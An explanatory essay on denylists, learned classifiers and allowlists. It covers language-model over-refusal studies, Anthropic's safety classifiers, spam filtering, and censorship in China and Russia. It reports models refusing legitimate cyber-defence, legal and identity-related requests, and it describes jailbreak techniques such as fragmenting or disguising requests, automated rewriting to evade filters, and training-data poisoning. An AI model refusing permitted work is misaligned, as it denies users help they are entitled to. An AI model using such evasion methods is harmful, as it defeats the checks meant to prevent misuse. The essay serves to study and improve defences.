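A trained model can behave somewhat like a word list even though nobody wrote one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Each conversation was one prompt and one reply, and the models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

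The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, although all of them came from legitimate defenders. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The researchers searched the prompts for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5 percent of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2 percent of the others. The researchers had to make an exception for PowerShell, an ordinary administration tool, because its name contains "shell".

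Defenders often need to discuss attacks to stop them. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3 percent of requests about analysing malicious software and none of those about reading logs.

The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned authorisation, the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When a prompt contained both such a claim and an attack word, the models refused half the time. The researchers had the prompts rewritten without the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. In one example, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition. Llama refused, but it answered in full when the rewritten prompt described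 a "challenge" and a wish to improve skills.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as suspect because people often use false ones in jailbreaks. That would be reasonable, since the model can't check who is writing.

But word matching can explain only a small share of the refusals. The percentages imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained a listed word, and that about 250 of the 291 refused prompts contained none. The researchers also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the attack words and the claims of permission scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse anything close in meaning to an attack,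 which includes much defensive work. This is harder to fix than a word list, where the entry causing the problem can be deleted.

The study probably overstates the refusal rates, because it detected refusals with a list of phrases. The list included "potentially harmful" and "could be misused for", so a model that answered fully but added a warning counted as refusing. In a check of 200 responses, the list marked 50 percent as refusals, while human readers marked 35 percent. Questions about exploits are especially likely to draw such warnings, which may account for part of the gap between the refusal rates of 30.5 and 11.2 percent. The paper also calls the prompts without attack words "semantically equivalent" to the others, but its main comparison uses different requests from students, so the 2.72 ratio reflects what they asked for as well as how they worded it. The rewriting test is better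 evidence, but its results cover only the claims of permission.

### Measurements on other models

Researchers call the refusal of innocent prompts over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured it in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On innocent prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.26 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7 percent for Airavata, an Indian model.

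The models that refused more innocent prompts were not reliably safer. Airavata still gave harmful answers to 11.7 percent of harmful prompts. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused only 0.8 percent of innocent prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16 percent of harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was close to zero. This suggests that some models are much better than others at telling harmful prompts from innocent ones. Because the models were trained differently, the comparison doesn't show that a developer can make a given model less strict without getting more harmful answers.

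Some of the refusals affected people the safety training was presumably meant to protect. Llama 3.1 refused 16.3 percent of innocent prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When someone told an earlier Llama model that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, it replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Abuse of a group often names the group, so a model can learn to treat the name as a warning sign.

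Most of the models in that audit are from older generations. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, refused at most 0.5 percent of the paragraphs in any of three languages.

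Llama 3.1, from 2024, refused 18.8 percent of the paragraphs in English, and 69 percent when the prompt began by stating that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. On a separate set of innocent prompts, claims of legal authority significantly increased refusals in every model but Qwen 3. Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus refused more often after such a claim than after an instruction to ignore the usual content restrictions. Kucherenko and colleagues did not establish why, but the same pattern appeared in the cyber-defence competition.

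In Anthropic's own tests, its larger models now rarely refuse innocent prompts themselves. The company reported very low refusal rates on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It also placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. But these tests don't count prompts that a separate classifier blocks before the model can answer.

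### When false positives are worth accepting

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions.

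That average hides large differences between users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 passed about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist could hardly use the model for work, though someone editing letters with it might never have noticed the classifiers.

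Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to block almost all biology at launch. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Such a person can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, so the classifiers also blocked a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely innocent. Anthropic argues that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company improved the classifiers.

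For harm on that scale, blocking 101 innocent prompts for every harmful one is easy to justify, especially if a wrongly blocked user still gets a somewhat worse answer from another model. The argument is weaker for insults or petty fraud, where one success does far less damage. The argument also assumes that blocking a harmful prompt prevents the harm, but an attacker can reword the prompt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The operator would still block the same innocent prompts but get much less protection.

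False positives can also drive people to other models. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different models, said in Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes security specialists who face refusals even when a product's owner has asked them to test it. Specialists whom the model companies have vetted for looser limits complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Some have moved to open models they run themselves, and the head of one security company said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) warns that increasingly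 restrictive models slow down teams responding to live attacks, while the attackers face no such limits.

An operator can reduce false positives by hiding the filter. Anthropic did this at first with a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. The hidden safeguard acted on 0.03 percent of queries. But *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the secrecy could do more damage than the blocks, because many more users would suspect interference whenever an answer looked odd. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

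The company has since narrowed its other classifiers. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe innocent uses in detail, then retrained it on new examples. In testing, this cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, though it still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection. The company could remove them because a classifier can learn to tell a question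 about a vaccine from one about a weapon, whereas deleting the word *virus* from a denylist lets both through.

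## Learned classifiers in place of word lists

Whoever writes a denylist has to decide which words matter and how senders will vary them, whereas a classifier learns both from messages that people have already sorted. Spam filters used this method long before language models had safeguards.

### Graham's spam filter

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. One rule, which looked only for the word "click", caught 79.7 percent of the spam he had collected and wrongly blocked 1.2 percent of his other mail. Further rules caught less and less, and when he made them stricter, they blocked more legitimate messages.

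He then tried statistics. He started with two collections, one of spam and one of other mail, each with about 4,000 messages. A program counted how often every word occurred in each collection, including words in the technical headers and the formatting code. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* innocent ones, its spam probability is

(b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Suppose a word occurs 60 times in 4,000 spam messages and three times in 4,000 innocent ones. Graham's filter doubles the innocent count, so the word's spam probability is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.0015), or about 0.91. Without the doubling, it would be 0.95. Graham added the doubling because he thought losing a real message was much worse than receiving spam. A word found only in spam gets 0.99, one found only in innocent messages gets 0.01, and one found in neither gets 0.4.

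When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For two words with probabilities *p* and *q*, the result is

p × q / (p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. A message with both words and no other evidence therefore scores

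0.97 × 0.99 / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 / 0.9606 = 99.97 percent

The filter blocks anything above 90 percent.

This calculation assumes that words occur independently of each other and that half of all mail is spam, as Graham (2003) explains in *Better Bayesian Filtering*. These two words plainly don't occur independently, so the formula overstates the evidence from the second word. The assumed spam rate is about right for email, but where one item in 10,000 is harmful, the same two words would give a probability of only 24 percent.

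On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, compared with about 203 for the "click" rule, and blocked no innocent mail. He had tested it on only about 4,000 innocent messages, so the true rate of false positives could plausibly have been as high as about one in 1,300. By January 2003 he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 innocent messages, or 0.06 percent, excluding a few doubtful cases such as mail sent to him because of a mistyped address. In the latest month, the filter had let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages.

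### Why it did better than the rules

Graham's filter also counts innocent words, whereas a rule that looks for "click" ignores the rest of the message. If the message with the two sexual words also contains two words that score 0.01, the formula gives about 25 percent and the message gets through. Words such as "though" and "tonight" lowered the score because spammers rarely used them. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password because Graham's friends wrote about it and spammers didn't.

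The program also found evidence that no one would have thought to list. The code for bright red text, "ff0000", was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. Ordinary mail almost never contains an obscene word with a zero in place of the *o*, so the filter learns to treat that spelling as stronger evidence of spam than the normal one. It can do this only for spellings that have appeared in earlier mail. A sender with millions of forms to choose from can use a new one every time, and each will score a harmless 0.4. The sender still has to disguise the rest of the message and the headers, and in 2003 Graham wrote that he had no trouble catching spam with broken-up words.

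The filter also adapts as the mail changes. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that every deletion would add an example to one of the collections. Each user would then have a different filter, which would be harder for spammers to test against than one that everyone shares. By 2003 a company was already running customers' mailings through SpamAssassin to tell them whether the mailings would be blocked.

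A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it learns from, though. Pantel and Lin tested a similar filter in 1998 that caught only 92 percent of spam, with 1.16 percent false positives. Graham attributed its weaker results mainly to ignoring message headers, and partly to a small training set of 160 spam messages and 466 others.

Graham did not expect his filter to stop everything. One of the four messages it missed was a few neutral sentences and a link, and seemed to come from someone who had just finished a homepage. The words in such a message give a filter no sign that it is spam. But he argued that few people would click on the link, since even spam with an exciting sales pitch got responses from at most 15 people in a million. A filter that forced spammers to write dull messages would therefore put some of them out of business, even if some messages got through.

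### Spammers who study the filter

Graham noted in 2003 that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled what would happen when they did, treating filtering as a game in which the spammer loses a little for each change to a message and gains if it gets through. One experiment used 481 spam messages and 2,412 innocent ones from a mailing list for linguists. A standard filter of Graham's general type missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each.

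They then built a filter that computes how a spammer would alter a message to get past the standard filter with the least effort, and treats any message that could be the result as suspicious. It missed 93 of the altered messages, about as many as the standard filter had missed on unaltered messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164, while the standard filter missed 408.

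These results assume that each side knows the other's methods and costs. The main experiment also assumes that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, their strategies never stabilized. The filter learned to treat words that had helped spam get through in one round as signs of spam in the next. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail.

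A spammer can beat a filter without fully knowing how it works. In their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam to the filters, because spammers were already doing that. But a spammer who chose words by comparing public collections of news and spam could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 or fewer words. A spammer who could also send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 30.

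The filter that did better on ordinary mail was easier to fool in this way. It had 31 percent fewer false negatives than the other, but an attacker who sent enough test messages could defeat it by adding nine words, compared with 29 for the less accurate filter. It relied more heavily on a few very telling words, which the attacker could find by testing. A filter's score on past mail is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against someone trying to get past it.

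The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Adding words to spam had cut the amount the filters blocked by 63 to almost 100 percent. After retraining on examples of the altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this test didn't respond by looking for new words. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

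Retraining also lets attackers corrupt the filter, because they send some of the messages it learns from. In 2008 Nelson and co-authors showed that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of a filter's training messages could make the filter unusable. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and it starts to block legitimate mail.

### Training a classifier from a written policy

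Graham trained his filter on thousands of real spam messages. A company that wants to stop its language model from helping with chemical weapons has few real examples, and it can't wait for more. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, had language models write the examples. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written policy that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For example, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry.

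A language model without safety training then wrote questions of each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translated and reworded these examples and put them in the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers added a large pool of harmless material so that the classifiers would not learn to flag every mention of a chemical. When the policy changes, the company can rewrite the constitution and generate a new set of examples.

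They used the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier, each a language model adapted to this task. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. A late stop lets the user read text that should have been blocked, as happened with the Chinese chatbots whose filters acted after most of the text had appeared. In one test of Anthropic's system, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one tester briefly appeared to have beaten the classifiers.

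The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that someone without training needs help with many steps of a complex process and can't tell which answers are wrong, so occasional successes are of limited use. If each of ten steps has an independent 60 percent chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. In practice, a trick that works for one question will often work for the next, so the chances are not independent.

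Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype by attacking it (red-teaming), and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. The highest-scoring reports mostly used harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers that gained points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

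However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which was too much for a commercial service. The researchers then built a second system with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The share that succeeded fell from 86 percent with safety training alone to under 5 percent. The second system raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

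These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which was far too strict to use. The second system was practical, but it had been tested only on attacks that a program had assembled in advance.

### Reading the question, the answer and the model's internal state

Anthropic's researchers later attacked their own design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in innocent-sounding substitute terms that made sense only alongside the question.

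Both tricks can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32 and 49 percent when the questions and answers were disguised in two different ways. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive a poor answer, but the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

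The researchers then replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the new classifier over 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 over 695,000 attempts on a system of the older type. Only one jailbreak against the new classifier worked on all eight questions used in this round, and it took 100 hours to find. Four had done so against the older type, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. The new classifier cost 50 percent more to run.

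To reduce computation, a small classifier checked every conversation and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Fairly frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Their final version makes the first check cheaper still by using the protected model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results, together with a constant *c*:

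score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Giving each training conversation a single label causes a problem for a probe that must score conversations as they unfold. If two conversations open with the same words and only one turns harmful, simple training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent for the opening, although the opening is harmless. The researchers gave most weight in training to the points where the probe scored harm highest, so it could rate the opening as harmless and give a high score only once clearer evidence appeared. They also averaged the score over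 16 tokens, which made a single odd word less likely to set off the probe.

The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier on recorded jailbreak attempts, though it flagged more innocent science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. Recorded attempts are a weak test because the people who made them were attacking other systems. Researchers at Anthropic had warned in earlier work on probes that such results need checking against attackers who adapt.

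In the finished system, the probe scores every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Computing cost (older type = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
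| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 system. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

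The evidence on security is promising but thin. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. It worked, but not on every one of the eight questions. If the system had been no stronger than the oldest design, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses on average in that many attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The bounty programme may also have missed weaknesses that better-equipped attackers could find. Its participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question, for the third design in the table, but outside experts found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

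### Other filters, and attackers who adapt to them

Most studies of jailbreaks test the model alone, although many services also run filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published jailbreak techniques against seven models with filters on input and output, using 417 harmful requests and 417 innocent ones on the same topics. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of the six filters. Many jailbreaks that work well on a model without filters produce prompts that look strange or openly malicious, which a filter can easily detect.

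Detection by at least one filter is a generous standard, because an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. One technique, which hides the request in a programming task, got past OpenAI's moderation service at the input stage 97 percent of the time in tests with one model. OpenAI's o3, a general model used as a filter, flagged 99 percent of the same prompts. The filters also differed greatly in how they treated ordinary, undisguised requests.

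| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 96% | 6% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard and o3 were the two filters that stopped the most jailbreaks. But Prompt Guard also flagged every innocent request, so its result doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per conversation. The innocent requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, so error rates would be lower on everyday traffic. Several of the protected models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, date from 2023.

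The attackers in these tests did not know that a filter was there. Xin and colleagues therefore ran another small experiment, using a technique in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model gives a harmful answer. Without a filter, the technique succeeded 97.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's moderation service reduced that to 28.4 percent. When the researchers had the program keep rewriting until the answer also got past the filter, the success rate rose to 88.3 percent.

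They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes. With this filter the increase was small, because the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4 and a program did all the work. This was one of the weaker filters in the table, and a stronger one might have taken more rounds to defeat. Still, the result fits a broader finding from October 2025 that adaptive attackers could defeat many published defences that had looked strong in their original tests.

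### What a jailbreak now costs

The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

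The AI Security Institute's testers have kept finding jailbreaks since then. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

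A single model can also be harder to jailbreak on some subjects than on others. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributed the improvements to developers' effort and investment, and said that greater capability alone did not make models safer. Developers have concentrated on a few subjects where a single successful jailbreak could be catastrophic. For more ordinary crimes, there may be little protection beyond the model's own training.

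Differences between companies are just as large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. That was in July, before Anthropic narrowed a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, so some of the model's resistance may have come from blocking biologists' questions along with attackers'. In May, FAR.AI had tested the safeguards built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

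Classifiers have therefore made jailbreaks harder without ending the contest between attackers and defenders, much as Graham expected his filter to do with spam. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. Thirty hours of skilled work will deter a curious teenager and most petty criminals, but not a well-funded group that wants a weapon. Automated tools can also replace some of the skilled work with computing time.

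An attacker also needs to be able to make many test attempts. Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer could reasonably send 100,000 test messages to get ten million through, but not to reach a provider with only 1,000 accounts. The people who attacked Anthropic's final system had the company's permission and made nearly 200,000 attempts. A real user who triggered the classifiers that often would risk an account ban, a safeguard that a later section examines.

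But only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to do all the work of finding it. Anyone else who gets hold of it can use it with almost no effort until the developer discovers it and retrains the classifiers. Spam filters depended on quick retraining for the same reason. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an unmodified, publicly available jailbreak written for the previous model.

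## Default deny: listing what is allowed

A sender trying to evade a denylist can choose among 16 million readable forms of *casino*. An allowlist blocks every form that isn't listed, but it also blocks every legitimate item that nobody has listed. Somebody therefore has to find the legitimate items and update the list as they change, though the operator no longer has to find the harmful ones.

Even small gaps in an allowlist cause trouble, because people usually need many items. Suppose an office worker depends on 50 programs and web services, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being on the list. The chance that all 50 are on it is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent.

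An attacker can still get past an allowlist by disguising a harmful item as a listed one or by misusing something on the list. How hard that is depends on what the filter checks.

### Network connections and programs

Company firewalls commonly use default deny. Their rules list the connections that staff and servers need, such as requests to the company's website, and a final rule drops everything else. The firewall therefore blocks instructions sent to an intruder's program over an unlisted kind of connection, even if nobody has seen that program before.

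Iran applied a similar rule to a whole country in 2025. According to *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025), web traffic and look-ups of site names generally reached servers abroad. Every other kind of connection tested failed, including common types of VPN (virtual private network), which send a user's traffic through an encrypted link to a computer elsewhere. Because the web alone includes much that a censor would want to block, Iran also kept a denylist of site names within the permitted traffic, which blocked Instagram and Telegram but not Google.

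An operating system can check each program against an allowlist before running it. An entry can identify a program by a fingerprint of its file, but the fingerprint changes with every update, so somebody has to add a new entry each time. An entry can instead name the publisher that digitally signed the program. This saves work because the entry still applies after an update, but it also allows everything else the publisher has signed, including old versions with known flaws.

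Application control, the usual name for this kind of allowlist, is one of the eight defences in the *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency. The directorate considers these eight the most effective of the measures it recommends. According to its *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping*, it bases the model on its experience of responding to attacks, trying to break into networks and helping organisations adopt the defences. This is the judgment of people who see many attacks, and it doesn't measure how many infections application control prevents or how many hours of upkeep it needs.

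Some programs on an allowlist can run other programs. Python is an ordinary tool for programmers, but a computer that permits it will run any program written in Python. An allowlist that includes such a tool therefore permits many programs it does not list.

### The Great Firewall's exemption rule

People in China use tools such as Shadowsocks to reach banned sites. HTTPS connections begin with a partly readable message, but Shadowsocks encrypts every byte from the start, so its traffic looks entirely random. This design takes advantage of default permit, where a censor allows any traffic its denylist doesn't match, because random-looking traffic has no pattern to put on the list.

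On 6 November 2021, users in China began to report that their servers for these tools no longer worked. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the reason by sending thousands of specially made packets between computers in China and the United States. The firewall had no description of the tools' traffic. It exempted traffic that looked ordinary and blocked the rest. A connection could continue if its first packet met any of these conditions:

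- It began like a web request, either encrypted or unencrypted.
- Its first six bytes were printable characters, meaning the letters, digits and punctuation of ordinary English text.
- More than half of its bytes were printable characters.
- It had more than 20 printable characters in a row.
- Its bytes contained, on average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones.

The last condition is a crude test of randomness. A byte has eight binary digits, and in random data about four of them are ones. Most ordinary traffic has fewer, partly because programs fill unused space with zeros. The opening message of an encrypted connection from Google's Chrome browser averaged only 1.56 ones per byte. Random traffic seldom met any of the conditions by chance. For example, 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable, so the first six bytes of a random packet are all printable only (95/256)^6 of the time, or about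 once in 380 packets.

The rule also blocked harmless traffic that its designers had not listed as allowed. When Wu and colleagues sent strings of 6 to 36 Chinese characters in two standard encodings, China's firewall blocked all of them but let English text through.

To estimate how much ordinary traffic the rule would stop, the researchers tested it on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder between July and September 2022. It would have blocked 0.6 percent of them. Nearly all of these were probably false positives, because few people on an American campus need to evade Chinese censorship and many of the blocked connections began with the same few bytes, as ordinary programs' traffic does. The rate in China may differ, since people there use other software.

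A false positive rate of 0.6 percent is high for a rule meant to detect something rare. If one connection in 1,000 belonged to a circumvention tool and the rule caught every one, about six out of seven blocked connections would still be ordinary traffic. The firewall limited the damage by applying the rule to a small share of addresses. The researchers tested 5.5 million addresses abroad, and 98 percent were unaffected. Most of the affected addresses belonged to companies that rent out servers, where people tend to run circumvention tools.

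Even for these addresses, the firewall blocked only 26.3 percent of the connections that met none of the conditions, apparently at random. This cut false positives by about three quarters but helped users of the tools much less, because they make many connections. The chance of ten connections in a row all getting through was 0.737^10, or about 5 percent. After each block, the firewall usually cut off that user's access to the same server port for up to three minutes.

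The makers of the tools had been trying to avoid resembling forbidden traffic, but now their traffic had to resemble what was permitted. This turned out to be easy, because the firewall checked only how a packet looked, and a small change could make forbidden traffic match the list. On 13 January 2022 the researchers suggested that the tools start each connection with a few bytes that met one of the conditions, such as the first letters of a web request. Three developers had added the option by the next day. A later method mixed extra ones or zeros into the packet to get past the test of randomness, which made packets at most about 18 percent longer. Both methods still worked in February 2023.

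The firewall stopped this kind of blocking on 15 March 2023, according to later slides by Wu and colleagues. That was two days after the close of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president, and the blocking had started two days before a major Communist Party meeting. The dates suggest that the censors wanted more control during a politically sensitive period and accepted the false positives. But by the time the blocking ended, the most popular tools could also evade the rule, which may have made it less useful.

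### Russia's list of permitted sites

Russia's censors long relied on a denylist, which had nearly 2.5 million sites on it by the end of 2025. *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) describes how the government added an allowlist. In May 2025 the authorities began to shut down mobile internet regularly, saying that Ukrainian drones used mobile phone masts to navigate. By December there were about 2,000 shutdowns a month. People couldn't order taxis or pay by card, so the government allowed a few sites to keep working during shutdowns.

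The first version of Russia's list, in September 2025, had 57 sites, according to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026). They included the government services portal, major banks, online marketplaces and the state-backed messaging app Max. During a shutdown, filtering equipment in the operators' networks passes traffic to the listed sites and drops the rest. By December 2025, operators in 57 of Russia's more than 80 regions had introduced the system.

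Kolomychenko thought at the time that the allowlist was unlikely to become the normal state of the Russian internet soon. Russia had over six million companies and sole traders, most with their own websites or apps, and a list covering them all would need constant correction as sites changed addresses and hosting companies. Many sites also depended on foreign services, which would need entries too.

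She was right that a full list is hard to make, but the authorities went ahead with a short one. Over 60 percent of mobile internet sessions in Russia ran under restrictions in the first half of 2026, according to the Russian technology news site CNews (2026). Using about a billion sessions recorded by the monitoring company Vigo, *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports that only 30.5 percent of sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, were unrestricted in July. The unrestricted share was about 49 percent in Moscow itself and about 12 percent in three regions near the Ukrainian border.

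In November 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that the list had grown to more than 900 services, that it could not be infinite, and that mobile operators had almost reached the technical limit (Kommersant, 2026). That is about one service for every 6,700 businesses. Choosing sites by popularity would leave out some that people need. Shadayev gave the example of the platforms that run electric charging stations, which have few users, but those users can't do without them (Govorit Moskva, 2026).

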